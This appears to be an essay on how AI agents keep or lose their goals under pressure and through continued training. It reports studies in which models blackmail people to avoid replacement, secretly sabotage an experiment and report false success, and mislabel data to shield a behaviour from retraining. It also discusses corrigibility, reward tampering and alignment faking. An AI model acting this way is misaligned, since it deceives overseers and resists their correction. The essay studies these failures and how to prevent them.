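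Critics objected that the scenarios were artificial. Anthropic had closed off every harmless way for the agent to protect its goal, and had revised the prompts until its own models misbehaved often. Anthropic acknowledges that putting information about the affair next to the threat may have hinted that the agent should use it. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi describes a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line in the system prompt about the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing such a line would make the test fairer, but operators also write careless prompts, so a deployed agent could be given a similar line.

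A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real before acting. In 500 runs, it blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was a test. This suggests that the artificial setting may have made the results look better than they should, although a model's stated belief may not drive its behaviour. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such blackmail outside simulations.

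### Training that reduced the misbehaviour

Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its rate of blackmail from 96% to 37%. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would reduce it further. They think the misbehaviour arose because safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with almost no tool use, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on expectations it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about disloyal machines.

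They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime when a scenario tempted it to:

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model resists temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the model also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
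| A larger set with explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The model advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped much less than examples that included the reasons for it. The advice examples were the most efficient, even though the model never faced temptation in them. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the principles Anthropic wrote for it, the rate rose to 19%. Training another version on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

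Training on scenarios close to the test also failed to improve behaviour on broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios close to the test.

According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have achieved perfect scores on the original tests. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence because it too had trained on similar scenarios. It had also often said it recognised the tests, which was Anthropic's explanation for not publishing its full results (quoted in Willison, 2025). Later models' scores are stronger evidence because Anthropic stopped training on those scenarios.

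For adaptation, it matters more whether such improvements survive further training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments on smaller models, the benefits of the documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, and behaviour continued to improve. But that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so the benefits might not survive training that rewarded only finishing programs, as in the experiments with Absolute Zero, or only defeating attackers.

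### Newer models and a real incident

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new failures in then-current models. In one simulated research project, an agent objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and its manager overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. Ten other models never hid interference in 200 runs, but many of them interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

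In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% when told that training would penalise the opposite label. Some Claude models wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to protect the behaviour from training. Such an evaluator would preserve a value during adaptation by deceiving the people in charge of it. When given an explicit option to decline, Mythos Preview mislabelled only 4.4% of the transcripts.

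GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabelled far fewer under the original prompt, at 11.1% and 1.1%. But all the transcripts showed a Claude model refusing over concerns typical of Claude models, so this is not a fair comparison between developers. Lynch and colleagues also stress that they deliberately looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so their rates do not predict how often such failures happen in real use.

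Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour in tests to be roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning during one incident in real use, and that audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. It found no single cause in the model's training. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common across successive models, but the later Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour.

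### What the steadier agents had in common

Newer models resisted direct pressure better than older ones, but the models differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal in an inherited record and still failed to act on it, so extended reasoning alone is not a sufficient explanation. The same model's resistance could also vary between settings. GPT-5 mini recovered from another agent's drift in the trading simulation, but it gave up the speed constraint completely when comments in the code appealed to security.

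Comparisons that keep the model fixed are more informative. A clearer system prompt removed drift that occurred with a vaguer one. Agents refused less reliably when their notes covered only finished tasks, but notes that included past refusals largely prevented this. Training that included reasons worked where training on correct choices alone mostly did not. In each case, the agent kept to its goal better when its context or training covered the part of the goal that was at risk. Marek and colleagues' remedy for forgetting worked similarly.

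Stating an agent's goal more strongly does not always make it safer. In the trading simulation, telling the agent that it had only one goal almost eliminated drift under direct pressure. In the blackmail tests, Anthropic found that removing language that gave the model a strong goal reduced harmful behaviour. Strengthening a goal to help an agent resist pressure may therefore also make it more willing to break other rules when someone tries to replace it. The hospital would need its agent to follow the emergency department rule under pressure and still let the staff switch it off.

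## Ways to protect a goal during adaptation, and their costs

Suppose the hospital's agent has learned to keep records available and must now learn to stop a new attack. If training can change its parameters freely, the agent may lose the goal of keeping records available, but if training can hardly change them, it may never learn to stop the attack. This is an example of the *stability-plasticity dilemma*, in which a learning system has to be stable enough to keep what it has learned and plastic enough to learn more. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) explains that these two requirements place opposing demands on the same parameters.

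The dilemma is at its worst in a system with only one parameter, *a*. Suppose the old task needs *a* = 1, the new one needs *a* = 3, and training minimises

(*a* − 3)² + *w*(*a* − 1)²

where *w* sets how strongly training protects the old task. The minimum is at *a* = (3 + *w*)/(1 + *w*).

| Protection *w* | Final *a* | Loss on the old task | Loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
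| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

With *w* at 9, the system keeps the old task almost intact but barely learns the new one. *From Weights to Features* (2026) calls this failure *intransigence* and notes that low forgetting alone does not prove success. Adding a second parameter that only the new task uses would remove the conflict.

Marek and colleagues therefore deny that learning and forgetting are inherently opposed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, found a more persistent trade-off in models that learned a series of classification tasks. Inside the models, greater stability was associated with less plasticity in all 150 combinations of model, grouping method and score tested, with an average correlation of −0.74. The combinations overlap, so they are not 150 independent tests. The correlation also covers only existing methods,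 so it does not show that a better method would face the same trade-off.

Kim and colleagues also found that models often retain much of what they appear to have forgotten. They retrained only the output layer of each trained model. For methods that replayed old examples or copied an older model's outputs, this closed 96% to 99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together. For ordinary training, it closed about three quarters of the gap. An agent that stops following a rule may therefore still contain the information needed to follow it, though having that information is different from being committed to the rule.

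### Four kinds of protection

The hospital can separate the evaluator from the part that learns by keeping the test cases and scoring program on a machine the agent cannot write to. Training then cannot change the standard conditional validation uses to accept or reject each new version, just as self-play cannot change the rules of chess. But an update can still damage anything the tests don't cover.

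In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that fixed parts or outside guardians would work for AI systems at or above the human level. He expects the adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones. The system might also persuade or bribe people to change the parts it can't.

Another protection penalises movement of important parameters. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method for slowing the learning of such parameters works this way. Engineers first measure how sensitive the agent's behaviour on old cases is to each parameter. Training on the new task then minimises

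new loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of parameter *i*, Fᵢ is its importance, and λ is the overall strength of the penalty. The engineers need no old cases once they have calculated the importances. The drawback is that the penalty applies to a parameter as a whole. If a parameter matters only for nurses' logins at night, the penalty also resists changes that would affect nothing but pump traffic.

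With *replay*, engineers mix old cases into the new training data. The hospital might add a few hundred records of legitimate logins to every batch of attacks. It has to store those records or have the model generate substitutes, as Marek and colleagues did. The amount of forgetting also depends on how training uses the replayed material. When Marek and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a hardware design language, they also gave it general text from another source. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on that text almost eliminated forgetting. Training the model to predict the text itself caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn a second new kind of material.

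The last protection, *gradient projection*, changes the update itself. Before each step, engineers calculate which direction of change would reduce the threat fastest and which would harm the goal fastest. They then remove the part of the update that lies along the harmful direction.

### The price of removing the harmful component

A piece of geometry, offered here as an illustration, shows what gradient projection costs. Each possible update is an arrow starting from the agent's current parameters. Let *u* be an arrow of length 1 in the direction that best reduces the threat, let *h* be an arrow of length 1 in the direction that most harms the goal, and let A be the angle between them. The component of *u* along *h* has length cos A, so removing it leaves

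*u*′ = *u* − (cos A)*h*

For a small step, progress against the threat is proportional to how far the step goes in the direction of *u*. The full update scores 1. The trimmed one scores

*u* · *u*′ = 1 − cos²A = sin²A

| Angle A | Share of progress that remains |
|---|---|
| 90° | 100% |
| 60° | 75% |
| 45° | 50% |
| 30° | 25% |
| 10° | 3% |

How much protecting the goal weakens the adaptation depends on the angle between the update that counters the attack and the direction that harms the goal. At 90 degrees, protection doesn't weaken the adaptation at all. At 10 degrees, almost all of the update would harm the goal, so removing the harmful part leaves little defense against the attack. Above 90 degrees, the update already helps the goal, so it has no harmful part to remove.

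Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that no harmless direction makes more progress than *u*′. A harmless step must be at right angles to *h*, so its progress depends only on how closely its direction matches that of *u*′.

Protecting an old task can slow learning without making the final result worse. In the two-parameter system from the first section, the old task needs *a* = 1 and the new one needs *a* + *b* = 3. Training on the new task changes *a* and *b* equally, at 45 degrees to the direction that matters for the old task. Blocking the change in *a* halves the progress of a small step, but with *a* held at 1, *b* can still rise to 2, which satisfies both tasks perfectly. If *a* were the only parameter, the angle would be 0 and this protection would stop the system from learning the new task.

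The calculation holds only for small steps, because it treats each loss as a straight slope. At 10 degrees, a trimmed step has to be 5.8 times as long as the original to make the same progress, and the slope may change over that distance. If the agent already does the old task perfectly, the old loss is at its lowest point and has no slope, so there is no direction of fastest harm, although a large enough move would still do damage. Some methods therefore protect every direction to which the agent's old behaviour is sensitive.

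Engineers must also be able to measure the goal, because the direction *h* comes from a loss used as a proxy for it. Sun and colleagues used projection to keep safety training from harming a model's other abilities. The model answered 3.33% of a set of hard factual questions correctly before safety training, and training without projection cut this to 1.57%. Projection that protected only helpfulness left the score at 1.94%, while protecting truthfulness kept it at 3.17%.

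The harmful direction shifts as the parameters change. When Sun and colleagues calculated it only once, the score fell to 1.50%, no better than without protection. Recalculating it every five steps, with both abilities protected, kept the score at 3.35%. Recalculation takes time. In a related experiment, projection lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in 10,000 general examples took over 4 hours.

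### What the protections preserved in language models

Tests of these methods on language models mostly measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests after it has learned something else. Refusal is a behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about a goal.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, then trained it on mathematics problems or programming tasks. The table shows how often it gave harmful answers afterwards and how well it learned the new skill.

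| Protection | Harmful answers after maths training | Maths score | Harmful answers after code training | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Parameter penalty | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |

Replay and projection preserved nearly all of the refusals and lowered the score on the new skill by only 0 to 3 points. The parameter penalty left the model unsafe after the mathematics training and cut the programming score by more than half.

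The new data in these runs were harmless. Alssum and colleagues then made a tenth of the mathematics data harmful, as an attacker might, by including dangerous requests with compliant answers. Without protection, the model gave harmful answers 76.7% of the time. With projection, the rate was 16.6%, and with replay it was 2.3%. They attribute projection's weaker result to the fact that the harmful examples directly conflict with the refusals. Projection is meant to stop the loss on stored safety examples from rising, but it guarantees this only for small steps.

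Like adversarial training, replay made the model refuse more harmless requests. After the poisoned mathematics training, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% without protection. With a method that kept its internal activity on the new data close to the original, the model refused only 3.0% of such requests and gave harmful answers 2.7% of the time. But when Alssum and colleagues raised the harmful share of the data from 10% to 20%, the rate of harmful answers under this method jumped to 55.6%, while the rate under replay rose only to 3.5%. A hospital that had tested the method only against mild poisoning would not have discovered this weakness.

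Damage to an agent's goals can accumulate when it adapts repeatedly. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and programming in turn. Without protection, its safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6.

| Protection | Safety after three subjects | Skill in the new subjects |
|---|---|---|
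| None | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Parameter penalty | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Mixing in 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| SafeAnchor, which combines several methods | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Strict projection removed all change in safety-related directions. The relaxed version allowed some in layers that mattered less for safety, and it did better on both measures. This may be because strict projection removes movement both ways along each protected direction, so it also blocks changes that would improve safety.

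Replay did much better in Alssum and colleagues' experiments than mixing in safety examples did here. They stored the old model's output scores as well as the examples, which gives training more information about what to preserve, but the two studies also measured safety differently. Both studies found that the parameter penalty protects poorly.

SafeAnchor also uses a separate program to check the model's answers to 200 harmful requests after each subject, and adds further safety training if refusals have fallen more than 5% below their original level. Comparing each version with the original matters because a series of small losses could each pass a comparison with the previous version. Even so, the overall safety score fell by about 2 points per subject, to 81.6 after five subjects, compared with 24.9 without protection. Guo and colleagues tested only models with about 7 billion parameters,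 and they warn that a long enough series of subjects could use up the directions that are free of safety-related behaviour.

Projection can work well only if the directions related to safety are reasonably separate from the ones needed for learning. Guo and colleagues found that about eight directions per layer captured 90% of the variation related to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a separation in five open models and did not find it. They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved each model. Then they trained the models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, and removed the components of the finished update that lay in those directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability both fell. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced harmfulness at about the same rate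 but reduced mathematical ability faster.

In the illustration's terms, Ponkshe and colleagues found a small angle, while Guo and colleagues found a large one. Their methods may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues used the model's sensitivity on safety examples to find the protected directions, applied the projection at every training step, and trained on harmless data. Ponkshe and colleagues trimmed an update that already contained harmful lessons. The hospital's case could resemble either, depending on whether attackers can influence the training data.

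### Goals about changing goals

Instead of fixed parts, Goertzel proposes giving a self-modifying system a *metagoal*, a goal about how its other goals may change. If G(*t*) is the system's set of goals at time *t* and *d* measures the distance between two sets of goals, the metagoal is to modify itself so that

*d*(G(*t* + N), G(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(G(*t*), G(*t* − N))

for some *c* below 1, where N is the time between comparisons. Each change in the goals has to be smaller than the last by at least the factor *c*.

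The condition limits the total change. If *c* is 0.9 and the first change has a size of 1, all later changes add up to less than 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The goals will settle, but they may end up as far as 10 units from where they started. So the first changes matter most, and the system makes them when it has the least experience.

Goertzel does not expect real systems to meet the condition exactly. Surprises from outside will keep disturbing the goals, and he expects the changes to shrink to a small, steady level, like the movement of a damped spring that receives random kicks. This comparison makes the metagoal seem more protective than it is, because a spring also pulls back towards its resting position. The condition compares each set of goals only with the one before, so nothing pulls the system back to its original goals. Suppose each change is 0.9 times the size of the last plus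 0.01 from new disturbances. The changes then settle at a size of 0.1, and 100 changes of that size could move the goals 10 units if they all went in the same direction. Random disturbances would partly cancel out, but an adversary who could influence them would have reason to push in one direction.

The mathematics behind the proposal has another gap, which Goertzel partly acknowledges by describing his proofs as rough sketches. He relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, if a process brings any two starting points closer together by a factor below 1, repeating it leads to the same end point from anywhere. The metagoal only makes successive changes within one system shrink, which is a weaker condition. If the theorem did apply, systems that started with different goals would all end up with the same pattern of behaviour. The outcome would be stable, but it would not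 preserve the goals a particular designer had chosen.

Goertzel lists seven reasons why his argument might fail in practice, including a metagoal too weak to compete with the system's other goals, rare events that cause large changes, a distance measure that misses what matters, and self-modifications that gradually work around the metagoal. The distance measure looks like the biggest obstacle for a trained agent, whose goals are not written down anywhere. The hospital could use a substitute, such as the share of test choices on which two versions of the agent disagree, and reject any update that broke the condition. With *c* at 0.9, however, the next change permitted after 44 updates would be less than 1% of the first. The agent could then barely reinterpret its goal even when it needed to, such as when attackers began to steal login sessions instead of infecting machines.

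Goertzel also describes a looser metagoal, *moderated goal evolution*, which keeps the rate of goal change near a chosen target instead of reducing it towards zero. This lets the agent reinterpret its goals, but allows them to change without limit over a long enough time.

### When the protected goal is wrong

Each of these methods protects a bad goal as effectively as a good one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in a certain area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The realistic agent from Everitt and colleagues' earlier theorem avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because the foresight that protects its goal from corruption also leads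 it to avoid correction.

An agent is *corrigible* if it cooperates when the people responsible for it try to correct it or switch it off. Soares and co-authors introduced the term into AI safety research in 2015. Everitt and colleagues describe a design that comes closer to corrigibility. The agent uses its current reward function but plans as if that function would never change. It has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out, so when the user corrects it, it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. For the same reason, it has no incentive to prevent an accident from changing its reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting the user make changes.

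The main argument for giving the hospital's agent a firm goal is that the hospital has adversaries. If the staff can rewrite the agent's goal, an intruder with a stolen staff login can too. A commitment such as the rule about the emergency department also gives little protection if the agent drops it whenever someone presents a good reason, since attackers can invent one. And an agent that accepts many small revisions may end up with a goal that nobody would have approved in a single step.

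The argument for keeping a goal revisable is that its designers make mistakes. They work with proxies, and some faults in a proxy appear only after an unforeseen attack. The hospital's wishes also change, as when it banned staff from opening records on their own phones. Even a goal that nobody edits can have a different effect once the agent reinterprets it. Herd, Read and colleagues suggest in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that people are less vulnerable to this because their secondary goals acquire value of their own. Someone who helps the poor for religious reasons may continue after losing their faith. But this also allows people to acquire goals that nobody planned, so a design that prevents one kind of goal change can make another more likely.

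A capable agent might also protect a wrong goal by deceiving its trainers. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith examines the idea that an agent could keep its goals by performing exactly as its trainers wanted, which would leave nothing for training to correct. He doubts that this would preserve the goals completely. In his thought experiment, an altruist agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts their brain to reward good stacking. The altruist might come to love well-stacked bricks, because skills and values are hard to separate. If Carlsmith is right, such an agent could resist correction and still lose its goal.

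Everitt and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent treats its goal as something to learn. It tries to do what its users want but is uncertain what that is, so it takes their corrections as evidence. Under certain assumptions, its only reason to influence the corrections is to make them more informative. It can also give little weight to sources it considers untrustworthy, which would help against forged messages. However, the designers must specify in advance how corrections relate to what users want. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It might also pursue information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating its users.

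For the hospital, the case for a revisable goal seems stronger, as long as revisions can be made only through a channel that neither the agent's training nor an intruder can easily reach. The agent can then resist pressure from attacks and from its own updates, while the staff can still correct a mistake that would otherwise last indefinitely. Requiring two senior doctors to approve each revision in person would stop an intruder who had stolen one password. However, it would also delay an urgent correction at night, when the agent might be cutting off the wrong ward.
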